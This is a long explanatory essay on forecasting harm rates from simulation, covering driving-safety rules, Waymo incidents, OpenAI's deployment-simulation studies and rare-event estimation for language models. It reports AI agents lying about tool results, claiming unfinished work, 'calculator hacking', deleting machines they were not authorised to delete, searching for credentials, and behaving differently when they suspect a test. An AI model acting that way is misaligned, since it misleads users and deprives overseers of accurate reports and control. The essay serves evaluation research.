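European regulators accept simulation as evidence only if the manufacturer can justify trusting the simulator. The EU's Implementing Regulation 2022/1426, which covers the approval of fully automated vehicles, sets out a *credibility assessment* that closely follows UN guidelines. It examines five properties:

- **Capability:** what the simulator can represent, and the risks of relying on it.
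- **Accuracy:** how well it reproduces real measurements.
- **Correctness:** whether its data and algorithms are sound.
- **Usability:** what training and experience its users need.
- **Fitness for purpose:** whether it suits the conditions in which the vehicle will operate.

The manufacturer has to document the simulator's assumptions and limits and compare its results with physical tests. The UN guidelines also combine simulation with track tests, drives on public roads, an audit of the manufacturer's safety processes and monitoring after release.

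This approach makes a simulator's weaknesses harder to hide, but it doesn't provide a single accuracy threshold for trusting a simulated crash rate. An overall threshold might not have revealed the office simulator's error, which affected only the action that the new agent takes more often. An assessor would have had to ask about that action specifically. For a car, that could mean separate checks for hard braking, lane changes or construction zones.

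### Cars in a closed lane

In November 2026, three Waymo cars drove into an active construction closure on Route 101 near Burlingame, south of San Francisco. In a separate incident, a Waymo car appeared to try to get around a traffic break, in which the highway patrol holds back traffic. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* reports that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, effective November 11. Waymo had already faced restrictions and made corrections after similar incidents in May. It stopped freeway rides nationwide in response to the November order. Waymo had offered them in five of its 13 operating areas, according to Aguilar Prieto (2026), in *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*.

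The 82% reduction in injury crashes is consistent with the state's finding of an "imminent hazard". Waymo's comparison covers only surface streets, because Waymo has too few freeway miles for a separate freeway comparison. It also counts only crashes, so it would not include a car that drives into a closure without hitting anything, even on a surface street.

A simulator could easily miss such incidents for the same reason. In a replay with fixed traffic, a car that passed the patrol vehicle would have an empty road ahead and finish its trip without a collision. The developer would record a success unless the definition of harm also included driving past a police traffic break. The developer would also record a success if the car entered a closure with no workers in its path. A simulation that counts only collisions would miss cases where the car avoided one by luck.

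The scene also has to be in the simulator in the first place. Construction crews can arrange cones, signs and vehicles in countless ways, and the recordings contain only some of them. A formula by the statisticians Good and Turing estimates the gap:

$$\text{share of future scenes of an unrecorded type} \approx \frac{\text{types recorded exactly once}}{\text{scenes recorded}}.$$

Suppose a company has recorded 2,000 closures, and 60 of their layouts appear only once. About 3% of the closures its cars meet next will have a layout that isn't in the recordings. A fleet that passes 1,000 closures a month would meet about 30 of these. The estimate depends on how finely the company sorts the layouts, and it assumes that future closures resemble past ones. If the recordings come from city streets and the cars move to freeways, the true share could be much higher.

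A developer can add missing scenes by hand or have a world model generate them, but must first think of the scenes or know how to ask for them. The obvious step after an incident is to rebuild it in the simulator and change the software until the car behaves correctly, but passing that test shows only that the software handles the closure used to fix it. California will keep the restriction until Waymo demonstrates effective corrective action. Simulated tests would be more convincing if they used closures the engineers had not seen while fixing the software, and if drives with a human at the wheel confirmed that the simulator predicts how the software behaves at real closures.

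## Forecasting how language model agents will behave after release

A driving simulator that starts from a recorded scene becomes less reliable as the simulated car's path diverges from the recorded one. Chat model developers can avoid much of this problem by simulating only one step. They take a real conversation up to a user's message and have the new model write the next reply.

Reweighting the old model's replies instead would take an enormous amount of data. A language model writes one *token* (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token is a decision, so a reply's importance weight is a product of hundreds or thousands of ratios. If the divergence between the two models averages only 0.02 per token, reweighting would need about 485 million logged replies of 1,000 tokens each under Chatterjee and Diaconis's criterion.

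The developer doesn't need these ratios if they can run the new model. Many harms are also visible in the reply itself, for example when a model lies about what a tool returned, so a grader can identify them without knowing what the user did next. With $x$ for the conversation up to the user's message and $a$ for the reply, the estimate is

$$\hat h = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim d_{\text{old}}}\Big[\Pr_{a \sim \pi_{\text{new}}}\big(\text{the grader flags } a \text{ after } x\big)\Big].$$

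Marginalised importance sampling would also weight each conversation by $d_{\text{new}}(x)/d_{\text{old}}(x)$. The method described here treats that ratio as 1, which assumes that people will make the same requests of the new model and that its earlier replies would have led to similar conversations. It estimates a rate per reply instead of per episode.

### Deployment simulation, step by step

Williams and colleagues call this method *deployment simulation*. It has five steps:

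1. Draw user messages at random from recent conversations with the old model, and keep each conversation up to and including that message.
2. Have the new model write the next reply, in conditions as close as possible to those of the released product.
3. Run an automated audit of the new replies to look for kinds of misbehaviour that nobody has tracked before.
4. Fix a grading prompt for each kind of misbehaviour, and use the share of flagged replies as the forecast.
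5. After release, apply the same graders to real replies and compare.

The study uses about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026, covering the releases of GPT-5, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4. Of the 20 kinds of misbehaviour it examines, 11 are disallowed content, such as harassment or replies that reinforce a user's delusions. The other nine are mostly forms of deception, such as claiming to have finished work that the model hasn't done. The data exclude business customers, the programming agent Codex and any conversation with an attached file, so the forecasts cover only part of what people do with the models.

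The forecasts for GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 were retrospective. For GPT-5.4, Williams and colleagues registered forecasts on March 6, 2026, before its release. They then improved the simulation and registered new forecasts on April 20, after the release but before anyone on the team had looked at the outcomes.

### Good on direction, no better overall than last time's rate

OpenAI's usual way to compare models is a set of difficult prompts, taken from conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. Nine kinds of disallowed content allow a comparison with deployment simulation over three releases:

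| Real change in the rate | Comparisons | Simulation got the direction right | Difficult prompts got it right |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1.5 times | 13 | 12 (92%) | 7 (54%) |
| Smaller | 14 | 8 | 9 |

The difficult prompts failed to predict the direction of six of the larger changes. Three of those were in extremism, where no model gave a bad reply and the test therefore gave no prediction. Without extremism, the simulation got 9 of the 10 larger changes right and the difficult prompts got 7. Across all 20 kinds of misbehaviour, the simulation got 84% of the larger changes right.

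The forecast rates were usually close too. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports a median error of a factor of 1.5, so a typical forecast for a real rate of 10 per 100,000 would be about 15 or 7. On a logarithmic scale, forecast and real rates had a correlation of 0.91. A high correlation is easier to achieve here because some kinds of misbehaviour are always far more common than others. For GPT-5.4, the correlation calculated from the published rates is 0.88 for the simulation and 0.87 for a forecast that repeats GPT-5.2's real rates.

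Williams and colleagues had predicted that the simulation would beat this simple forecast. They scored each forecast rate $p$ by how improbable it made the real outcome, $K$ flagged replies out of $N$:

$$-\frac{1}{N}\Big[K\log p + (N-K)\log(1-p)\Big].$$

The simulation had the lower (better) score for 11 of the 20 kinds, but its average score was slightly worse. A sign-flip test reversed the signs of the 20 score differences in every possible combination. About 66% of the combinations favoured the simulation at least as much as the observed differences did ($p = 0.66$), so the test gives no support for an overall gain.

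This average depends heavily on the most common kinds of misbehaviour. Some of the rates per 100,000 replies were:

| Misbehaviour | GPT-5.2, real | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Needless requests for confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
| Help with violent wrongdoing | 25.0 | 15.9 | 15.9 |
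| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

Without the fabricated facts category, the simulation would have had a better average than the simple forecast. A copying error had put GPT-5.2's rate for that category at 74, which made the simple forecast look worse than it was. The test gave $p = 0.20$ before Williams and colleagues corrected the error.

The simulation also outperformed rates estimated from the difficult prompts in six of nine categories ($p = 0.047$), but the researchers corrected an error in that comparison after seeing the outcomes and don't count the result as confirmation.

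The simulation's forecast was closer than the old rate for eight of the 11 kinds of behavior whose real rate changed by a factor of at least 1.5, and for only three of the other nine. Assuming no change is hard to beat when rates barely move, but a developer who relies on it gets no warning that a new model is worse. The simulation did provide such a warning when it forecast, almost exactly right, that GPT-5.4 would lie about tools three times as often as GPT-5.2.

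### Why calculator hacking was 21 times too low

In *calculator hacking*, a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for something. This first appeared in GPT-5.1. Repeating GPT-5.2's rate would have been a much better forecast for GPT-5.4.

To find the cause of such errors, Williams and colleagues ran GPT-5.4 again after its release, this time on conversations from its own deployment. Let $r(X \to Y)$ be the simulated rate when model $X$ continues conversations that users had with model $Y$, and let $r(X)$ be the real rate of model $X$. The forecast error then splits into two factors:

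$$\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4)} = \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.2)}{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}}_{\text{changed conversations}} \times \underbrace{\frac{r(5.4 \to 5.4)}{r(5.4)}}_{\text{environment mismatch}}.$$

The first factor compares the same model in the same simulation on two sets of conversations. The second compares simulated and real replies from the same model in the same deployment. The two factors can have opposite effects and partly cancel.

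Environment mismatch caused most of the largest errors. With a perfect environment, the worst remaining error would have been a factor of about 2.5, so the mismatch must account for a factor of at least eight in calculator hacking. Williams and colleagues suspect that the main cause was software, since the simulated replies came from a different pipeline from the one that serves users. OpenAI has since addressed this. Calculator hacking was probably especially sensitive to the mismatch because it depends on how the model uses its browser.

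Changes in the conversations mattered less, which is plausible for successive models released only a few months apart in the same product. Williams and colleagues warn against assuming the same for a model with major new abilities, since people may ask it for different things. For the median category, the rate varied more from week to week within one release than between releases, though adjustments to the models' instructions may explain part of this. Williams and colleagues suggest using the most recent conversations.

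The audit in step 3 would have found calculator hacking before GPT-5.1's release. It found no new kind of misbehaviour in GPT-5.4's real conversations. An audit of this size should detect any new kind more common than about 3 per 100,000 if it detects every new kind that occurs at least ten times, but one past success is weak evidence that it does.

### Correcting a forecast with the last release

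If the simulation makes the same error for successive models, the developer can measure the error on the last release and remove it from the next forecast. With $A$ for the old model and $B$ for the new one,

$$\hat r(B) = r(B \to A) \times \frac{r(A)}{r(A \to A)}.$$

This correction uses real results from the old agent, whereas the rectifier needs real trials of the new one. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) uses part of this idea. It compares one simulation with another, so that faults in the pipeline cancel, and reports the relative change. Multiplying that change by the old agent's real rate gives the corrected forecast.

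In the office example, the old agent's rate is 0.21% in the log and 0.17% in the simulator, so the correction raises the new agent's estimate from 0.215% to 0.266%. That removes about half the error. The rest remains because the simulator is wrong only about acting at once, which the new agent does more often than the old one.

Williams and colleagues don't report testing this correction, but their published rates make a rough test possible. What follows from those rates is an inference, not their finding. Rates are per 100,000 replies:

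| Misbehaviour and model | Forecast | Corrected forecast | Real rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harassment, GPT-5.1 | 38.6 | 44.9 | 70.4 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.2 | 29.2 | 60.1 | 56.0 |
| Harassment, GPT-5.4 | 36.5 | 54.4 | 63.4 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.1 | 65.0 | 77.2 | 53.0 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.2 | 37.8 | 35.6 | 88.7 |
| Sexual content, GPT-5.4 | 92.1 | 81.4 | 110.2 |

The simulation underestimated harassment every time, and the correction improved every forecast. For sexual content, the correction made all three forecasts worse. Across all 27 comparisons between successive releases, the typical error was a factor of about 1.65 with or without the correction.

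The correction is unreliable when the old model rarely misbehaved. GPT-5's real rate for extremism was 0.1 per 100,000 and its simulated rate was 0.7, so the correction would have cut the forecast for GPT-5.1 from 1.3 to about 0.2, when GPT-5.1's real rate was 2.0. The correction also can't be used for a behaviour that first appears in the new model, such as calculator hacking in GPT-5.1, because there is no earlier error to measure. It fails too if the new model relies more on the part of the environment that the simulation gets wrong.

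A ratio measured with one version of the simulation also stops applying when the simulation changes. OpenAI changed its pipeline so much after GPT-5.5 that it couldn't fairly check the forecasts it had published for that model. It instead measured the new pipeline's error on GPT-5.5's own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content, where the errors were mostly consistent with chance, and 1.5 for deception and similar behaviour, where several were too large to be chance.

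### Agents that use tools

A programming agent may make hundreds of tool calls in one task to read files, run commands and contact other services. Developers often cannot rebuild everything those calls depended on, and giving an unreleased agent access to the live systems could cause the harms they want to forecast.

ToolEmu, a system that Ruan, Dong and colleagues introduced in 2023, avoided live systems by having a language model make up the tools' responses. Williams and colleagues build on that work, but start from real tasks. They took about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees using Codex and gave the model that simulates the tools four aids:

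- **The original run.** If the new agent makes the same call as the old one, the simulator can return the same result, including any temporary failure.
- **The code as it was at the time.** The simulator can run commands on a copy in an isolated container and return the actual output.
- **A database of past calls and responses.** These examples, taken from other conversations, show what a particular tool normally returns.
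- **Read-only access to network services.** The simulator can look up what a request would have returned without changing anything.

To test realism, the researchers showed GPT-5.4 the start of a task and two continuations, one real and one simulated, and asked it to pick the real one. It picked the simulated one in 11.6% of tests without the four aids and 49.5% with them, close to the 50% expected from guessing. Each aid they tested also helped on its own.

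OpenAI also publishes results of this kind of test in its system cards. In the *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), the judge picked the simulated run 47.5% of the time. The rate was lower for two later models, at 42% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 42.6% for GPT-6 Astra (*GPT-6 Astra System Card*, 2026). Both later tests used the newer GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge.

### What the realism test can't detect

A simulator can pass this test and still get the harm rate completely wrong. Suppose real runs contain a severe action 0.1% of the time and simulated runs never do, but the two are otherwise identical. A perfect judge would recognise the real run whenever it contained a severe action and would have to guess in all other cases. It would be right

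$$0.001 \times 1 + 0.999 \times 0.5 = 50.05\%$$

of the time. Telling that apart from guessing would take several million pairs.

Failing the test doesn't prove that the harm rate is wrong, either. The judge might recognize a simulated run from an odd file date that has nothing to do with harm. The two runs also come from different models, so the judge may be noticing the new agent's habits instead of faults in the tools.

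Williams and colleagues note that the original run helps less when the new agent takes a very different path from the old one. New kinds of harm are likely to occur on such paths, so this is another case of the coverage problem. An average score over all tasks can be close to 50% because the agent takes the usual path in most tasks.

Comparing harm rates directly is a better test. When GPT-5.4 repeated its own tasks with simulated tools, OpenAI found that its rates of misbehaviour roughly matched the real ones, within the margin of error. This supports the simulator for an agent whose runs it had already seen. Stronger evidence came later. The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take severe actions more often than GPT-5.5, and OpenAI reports that monitoring of its employees' real use found increases of similar size.

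OpenAI counts an action as severe if a reasonable user would probably not expect it and would strongly object to it, such as deleting cloud data without asking. In one real case, a user had authorised GPT-5.6 Sol to delete three remote machines. The model couldn't find them, so it chose three others and deleted work on those. OpenAI later simulated 54,218 tasks with both Sol and the newer GPT-6 Astra. Its monitor flagged severe actions in 73 of Sol's runs and 34 of Astra's, a drop of 53%. With so few cases, the true drop could be anywhere from about 30% to 69%, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance. Despite the overall drop, Astra searched for login credentials more often than Sol did.

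These figures count actions and stated intentions, not damage. If an agent deletes a simulated folder, the monitor can flag the deletion, but nobody learns whether a backup existed. OpenAI also treats the results as evidence about its own employees' use, not as a direct measure of what outside customers will experience.

### Users who answer back

Deployment simulation stops after one reply, so it needs no simulated user. Williams and colleagues simulated several turns in early experiments and found no meaningful improvement. This is unsurprising, because a grader can usually judge their categories from one reply.

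It could matter more for an agent that asks questions. In the office example, asking first still leads to harm 0.5% of the time because the agent can misread the answer. A simulation that stops at the question would miss those harms, which are 25 of the new agent's 315 per 100,000 sessions. Including them requires simulating users' answers, which have to be vague or mistaken as often as real people's are, because the agent would rarely misread answers that were always clear.

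OpenAI uses simulated users to test how its models handle conversations about mental health and self-harm. The simulated user responds to what the model writes, so a conversation can go wrong gradually. These users are deliberately adversarial, and OpenAI cautions that the resulting error rates don't represent ordinary use. The tests can reveal a weakness, but a developer can't use them to estimate how often harm will occur in real use without knowing how often real users behave like the simulated ones.

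### Whether the model can tell it is a test

A forecast will be too low if a model behaves better when it recognises a test. Williams and colleagues compared GPT-5.2's real conversations with simulated ones and with traditional tests, which included programming problems, mathematics and attempts to provoke misconduct:

| Sign of recognition | Real use | Simulated deployment | Traditional tests |
|---|---|---|---|
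| A separate copy of GPT-5.2 labels the record a test | 5.4% | 5.1% | 98.9–100% |
| The model's reasoning mentions an alignment test | 0.018% | within 2.6 times the real rate | 1.2–26.8% (alignment tests only) |
| The reasoning discusses grading or oversight | 0.12% | within 2.6 times the real rate | 0.84–76% |

The labels seem to depend mostly on format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called "solution.py". The real conversations that looked like tests came mostly from users trying out the model or asking for help with schoolwork.

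Agents have recently shown more awareness that simulated tasks are tests. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed this awareness in 9.6% of simulated tasks and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%. The rate in the original runs was 0.76%, although those runs came from several different models. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model showed such awareness, Astra still had 57% fewer severe actions than Sol. This check misses cases where a model recognises a test without mentioning it in its reasoning.

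Models may suspect a test during tasks that are also unusually dangerous. According to a reply to Williams and colleagues' forum post about the work, tool errors and unexpected file changes trigger this suspicion in real use as well as in simulation. Williams and colleagues note in their paper that unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour. Suppose the model became suspicious, and therefore careful, in 10% of simulated runs, and those runs would otherwise have contained half of the harms. The forecast would then be half the true rate.

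### Forecasts from public conversations

Outside researchers can't use OpenAI's private conversations, so Williams and colleagues repeated the forecasts with WildChat, a public collection of a million conversations. Its creators gave people free access to older ChatGPT models in 2023 and 2024 in return for permission to publish the transcripts. With 100,000 of these conversations per model, the forecasts were off by a factor of 2.44 on average, compared with 1.75 for recent private data. The WildChat forecasts were right about which of two models was better 63.9% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

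*Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (Sheahan and Carroll, 2026) extended the test to five OpenAI models and 19 kinds of misbehaviour. The correlation between forecast and real rates was 0.65, and 95% of the forecasts were within a factor of about 11 of the real rate. In the test, calculator hacking appeared in GPT-5.1 at a rate similar to the real one, although no one in WildChat had used that model. Outsiders usually can't read a model's private reasoning, but hiding it from the grader raised the average error for deception and similar behaviour only from a factor of 3.6 to a factor of 4.0.

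For the six kinds of misbehaviour most closely connected with agents, such as lying about tools or promising to work in the background, estimates from the public data had errors about 37 times as large as for the other kinds. About two-thirds of the sampled conversations had no more than two user messages, and 3% consisted only of a greeting, so the sample contains little of the long, tool-heavy work in which agents misbehave.

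Public conversations allow comparisons between companies, which can't share their private data with each other. Sheahan and Carroll gave 10,000 WildChat prompts to 15 models from four companies and had GPT-5.4 judge whether each reply was misaligned in any way. For the 11 models that also had published scores from Petri, Anthropic's tool for testing models in invented high-stakes conversations, the two rankings put 53 of the 55 pairs of models in the same order. Sheahan and Carroll suggest that ordinary conversations may reveal a general tendency that also governs severe misconduct, or that Petri's overall scores may mostly reflect common, less serious faults. They acknowledge that an OpenAI judge may favour OpenAI's models. A second judge gave almost the same ranking, but it was also an OpenAI model.

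## Rare and severe harms

Even the 1.3 million conversations behind OpenAI's deployment simulations are too few to reveal the rarest failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophic failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations. The chance that it appears at least once in a simulation of one million is

$$1-(1-10^{-7})^{1{,}000{,}000} \approx 9.5\%,$$

so the developer would probably never see it. A product with 100 million conversations a month would then have about ten of these failures every month.

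### What a clean record can show

A test with no harms still puts an upper limit on the harm rate. After $n$ independent episodes without a harm, the developer can rule out rates above about $3/n$ with 95% confidence. This is Kalra and Paddock's formula for miles driven without a death, applied to episodes.

| Episodes without a harm | 95% upper limit on the harm rate | Chance of seeing a one-in-10-million failure |
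|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 300 per million | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 30 per million | 1.0% |
| 1 million | 3 per million | 9.5% |
| 30 million | 0.1 per million | 95% |

The limit assumes that the test cases resemble real use and that the grader catches every harm. If the grader misses half of the harms, the limit doubles from $3/n$ to $6/n$. If the episodes are simulated, the limit applies to the simulator's harm rate, not the real one.

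### When the log contains no cases

Suppose the office agent can also delete folders, and the developer's greatest worry is that it will destroy a customer's only copy. The chances of each step are:

| Step | Old agent | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| The user makes an ambiguous request to clean up a folder | 0.1% | 0.1% |
| The agent deletes the folder at once | 20% | 50% |
| The folder was the only copy | 2% | 2% |
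| Severe harm, per million sessions | 4 | 10 |

A log of 100,000 sessions with the old agent would contain about 20 immediate deletions and, on average, 0.4 severe harms. About 67% of such logs would contain no severe harm at all, and then every estimator fails in the same way:

- *Reweighting* gives zero, because there is no harm to weight. If the log happened to contain one severe harm, its weight of 2.5 would give an estimate of 25 per million, which is two and a half times too high.
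- *A simulator* fitted to the log learns that deleted folders always have another copy, so none of its rollouts ends in severe harm.
- *A doubly robust estimate* is also zero, because the log contains no harm that could correct the simulator.

More data would help only slowly. Once the log contains a few severe harms, they account for most of the variance, and the doubly robust correction removes very little of it. Paired trials don't solve the problem either, since 1,000 live sessions with the new agent have only a 1% chance of including a severe harm.

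### Making dangerous events more common

Accelerated simulation reduces the number of rollouts needed to measure a rare event. The event must be possible in the simulator to begin with, so the office developer first has to add the missing harm by hand. Suppose they guess that 0.5% of deleted folders are only copies. They then proceed as follows:

1. Make the events that lead to harm more common in the simulator. Here, ambiguous clean-up requests go from 0.1% of sessions to 50%, and only copies from 0.5% of deleted folders to 50%.
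2. Run the new agent as usual. It still deletes at once half the time, so 12.5% of rollouts end in severe harm.
3. Weight each harmful rollout by its probability in the ordinary simulator, $p_0$, divided by its probability in the altered one, $q$.
4. Average over all $n$ rollouts:

$$\hat h = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{p_0(\hat\tau_i)}{q(\hat\tau_i)}\,\mathbf{1}\left[\hat\tau_i \text{ contains a severe harm}\right].$$

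Each harmful rollout has a weight of (0.001/0.5) × (0.005/0.5) = 0.00002. Multiplying this by 12.5% gives 2.5 per million, the harm rate in the ordinary simulator. To measure that rate with a relative standard error of 10%, the developer would need about 40 million ordinary rollouts but only about 700 accelerated ones.

As in off-environment evaluation, the agent's action probabilities cancel, so the method also works for an agent whose inner workings are unknown. Any harm that can happen in the ordinary simulator must remain possible in the altered one, or the estimate will leave it out.

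### Speed-ups in driving tests

The office developer knew which events to make more common, but danger in traffic can arise in many ways. In *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation*, O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues (2018) therefore used a program to search for the conditions to make more common. They first trained models of human drivers on recordings of highway traffic. The program then simulated a batch of drives, picked out the most dangerous 1%, shifted the starting positions, speeds and driving styles towards those cases, and repeated the process. In the resulting traffic, other vehicles tended to box in the car under test, and those behind it drove 20% faster than usual.

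The method produced between 2 and 20 times as many dangerous events as ordinary simulation. For the rarest event they measured with their first driving system, the estimates were:

| Method | Simulations | Events per million | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1,300,000 | 12.4 | 3.1 |
| Ordinary | 100,000 | 20.0 | 14.1 |
| Accelerated | 100,000 | 19.8 | 8.9 |

This comparison leaves out the simulations used in the search, which took another 500,000 at the settings O'Kelly and colleagues report. Running all 600,000 as ordinary simulations would have given a standard error of about 4.5 per million, half that of the accelerated estimate. The search is more worthwhile when the event is rarer or a shorter search is enough. For a second driving system, a search of 20,000 simulations was enough, and the standard error for the rarest event fell from 46 to 18 per million.

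For this second system, however, the accelerated estimates were lower than the ordinary ones at all four danger levels. At one level they were 190 per million, compared with 432. The difference may be due to chance, but it could also arise if the altered traffic seldom produced some kinds of danger. The few cases of those kinds would have very large weights, and a sample that missed them would give too low an estimate.

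Changing many things at once makes the weights more uneven, as long episodes do when a developer reweights a log. O'Kelly and colleagues altered about 500 quantities and had to restrict the search to keep the calculations stable. In *Intelligent driving intelligence test for autonomous vehicles with naturalistic and adversarial environment* (2021), Feng, Yan and colleagues instead change the behaviour of only a few vehicles, and only at critical moments. All other vehicles drive normally, so their choices don't affect the weights. This suits road accidents, since about 91.5% of fatal injuries in US crashes in 2018 involved only one or two vehicles. Feng, Yan and colleagues report that their method reduces the test miles needed by "multiple orders of magnitude".

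In *Dense reinforcement learning for safety validation of autonomous vehicles*, Feng, Sun and colleagues (2023) trained the surrounding vehicles to find dangerous moments. According to Mcity, the University of Michigan's test facility, the training data leave out long stretches in which everyone behaves as expected and keep moments such as a driver running a red light. The method made testing 1,000 to 100,000 times faster. The researchers also tested a real car on closed tracks, surrounded by simulated traffic.

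These speed-ups aren't directly comparable with O'Kelly and colleagues' factor of 2 to 20. The number of ordinary simulations needed is inversely proportional to the event's probability, so the possible gain is larger for rarer events.

### A precise estimate of the wrong rate

Accelerated simulation removes the random error that comes from having too few rollouts. It doesn't correct the simulator. In the office example, the developer guessed that 0.5% of deleted folders were only copies, but the true share is 2%. All figures below are per million sessions:

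| Rollouts | Standard error, ordinary | Standard error, accelerated | Simulator's bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 700 | 60 | 0.25 | −7.5 |
| 70,000 | 6.0 | 0.025 | −7.5 |
| 40 million | 0.25 | 0.001 | −7.5 |

With 70,000 accelerated rollouts, the 95% interval runs from 2.45 to 2.55 per million, while the true rate is 10.

Bias is often worst for rare events because the simulator has the least data on them. If a log has 20 deletions and no losses, the true share of deletions that remove the only copy of a file could plausibly be as high as about 14%, so the developer's figure of 0.5% was little more than a guess. Relative errors also multiply along the path to harm. If the simulator had also generated clean-up requests half as often as they really occur, the estimate would have been eight times too low instead of four.

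Both driving methods depend on how accurately they model ordinary traffic. O'Kelly and colleagues say their probability is only as meaningful as their estimate of ordinary traffic. Feng, Yan and colleagues call their results unbiased, but only relative to their simulated traffic. They fitted that traffic to daytime highway driving on dry roads, so it contains no evidence about crashes at night or in the rain. They checked it by comparing speeds and gaps between vehicles over about 20,000 simulated kilometres. This shows that ordinary driving looks right, but not that the simulator produces the right number of crashes.

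### Rare outputs from language models

A rare failure in a language model can come from an unusual input or from an unlucky random choice while the model writes its reply.

Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, estimated how often random inputs would lead small models to produce a particular token. The models always chose their most likely next token, so whether the token appeared depended only on the input. The true probabilities, which they measured with about 4.3 billion inputs, were between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Wu and Hilton tested two groups of methods, allowing each method only about 65,000 runs of the model. One group searched for inputs that produce the token and then reweighted them. The other fitted a distribution to the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes before its output, and extrapolated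 to values rare enough to produce the token. Both groups did better than ordinary sampling, and the search methods did best.

A search can work only if it finds an example. Wu and Hilton imagine a model that computes a cryptographic hash, a function that scrambles its input. Finding an input that gives a particular hash is practically impossible, yet the probability of that hash is easy to calculate. If a model misbehaves only after a secret password, a search could likewise fail to find the misbehaviour. Their experiments used artificial strings as inputs and single tokens as outputs, which is far simpler than the behaviour of an agent.

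Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found that on the same test the search methods often returned zero for the rarest tokens. Wu and Hilton had used the true probabilities, which a developer wouldn't have, to adjust such estimates before scoring them. Parulekar and Liu propose a method that breaks a rare event into more common steps. It estimates how often activations get part of the way to the target, then how often those get further, and multiplies the results. This method was generally the most accurate when they penalised overestimates and underestimates about equally. When they penalised underestimates much more heavily, the older extrapolation method scored best because it tends to overestimate. They traced some of their own method's worst underestimates to the distribution they had fitted to the activations, not to too little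 sampling, so a wrong model was again the main problem.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, instead studied the randomness in how a model picks its replies. They sent five models the same 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B, for example, complied with only 1.6% of them when it gave its most likely reply, but when it gave 10,000 random replies to each request, it complied at least once with 74% of them. To estimate the small probability of a harmful reply, they sampled from a less safe version of the model and weighted each reply by how likely the original model was to write it. This took 10 to 20 times fewer samples than ordinary sampling, and 500 samples were enough to estimate a probability of about one in 10,000.

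Estimates of the chance of a harmful reply vary enormously with the wording of a request. In one case, an ordinary rewording raised Llama-3.1-8B's estimated chance from about one in 8 million to 28%. An accurate estimate for one wording is a poor guide to the risk in deployment, where users will ask in many ways. The tests covered single replies from models that don't reason before answering. To estimate the risk in a longer conversation, the developer would also need a model of the user, which would have its own bias.

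### Extrapolating to deployment scale

Jones and colleagues forecast the risk of a large deployment from a small set of queries. They estimate each query's chance of producing the harmful output and look at how the highest chance grows as the number of queries increases. If $Q(n)$ is the chance for the riskiest of $n$ queries, their method assumes that

$$-\log Q(n) = c\,n^{-\gamma}$$

for large $n$, where $c$ and $\gamma$ are constants. Each tenfold increase in queries then multiplies $-\log Q$ by the same factor. In an invented example:

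| Queries | Chance for the riskiest query | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 1,000,000 | measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 15,000 | forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 3,000 | forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 780 | forecast |

The forecast depends heavily on a few measurements. If the second measurement had been 1 in 50,000, the last forecast would be about 1 in 180. In practice, Jones and colleagues fit the curve to the ten riskiest queries.

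Of the misuse forecasts that used 900 queries to predict the risk at 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes and models, 72% of the forecasts for the riskiest query were that close. The method's forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fits a bell curve to all the queries.

The researchers tested deployments at most about a thousand times larger than the evaluation, using the same kind of query. They expect the method to extend to billions of queries, but their tests don't support extending it that far. A failure with a separate cause, such as a phrase that appears in one query in a million, may leave no sign in the first thousand queries.

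### Using the estimates to decide on a release

Jones and colleagues hope that forecasts like theirs will let developers prevent harms before they happen. O'Kelly and colleagues argue that developers need to know how likely each failure is in order to decide which to fix first. Deciding whether to release an agent requires a more accurate estimate, because the decision depends on the absolute rate. Suppose the office developer will release the new agent only if it causes fewer than 5 severe harms per million sessions. If the developer relied on the simulator's estimate of 2.5, it would release the agent even though the true rate is 10.

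One response is to count *near misses*, which are common enough to measure. For the office agent, a near miss is an immediate deletion of a folder that turns out to have another copy. There are 49 of these for every severe harm, so even a modest log contains some, and reweighting them gives the correct result that the new agent is two and a half times as dangerous as the old one. But this works only while the ratio of near misses to severe harms stays the same. A later version might make half as many immediate deletions but choose folders less carefully, so that 10% of those it deletes have no other copy. Near misses would fall by more than half, while severe harms would rise from 10 to 25 per million.

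Developers can also choose the wrong measure of a near miss. O'Kelly and colleagues define a dangerous event by the shortest time to a collision, measured from the centre of the car. This measure is biased towards sideswipes over front and rear collisions, although front-to-rear crashes make up nearly half of the injury crashes in Waymo's record.

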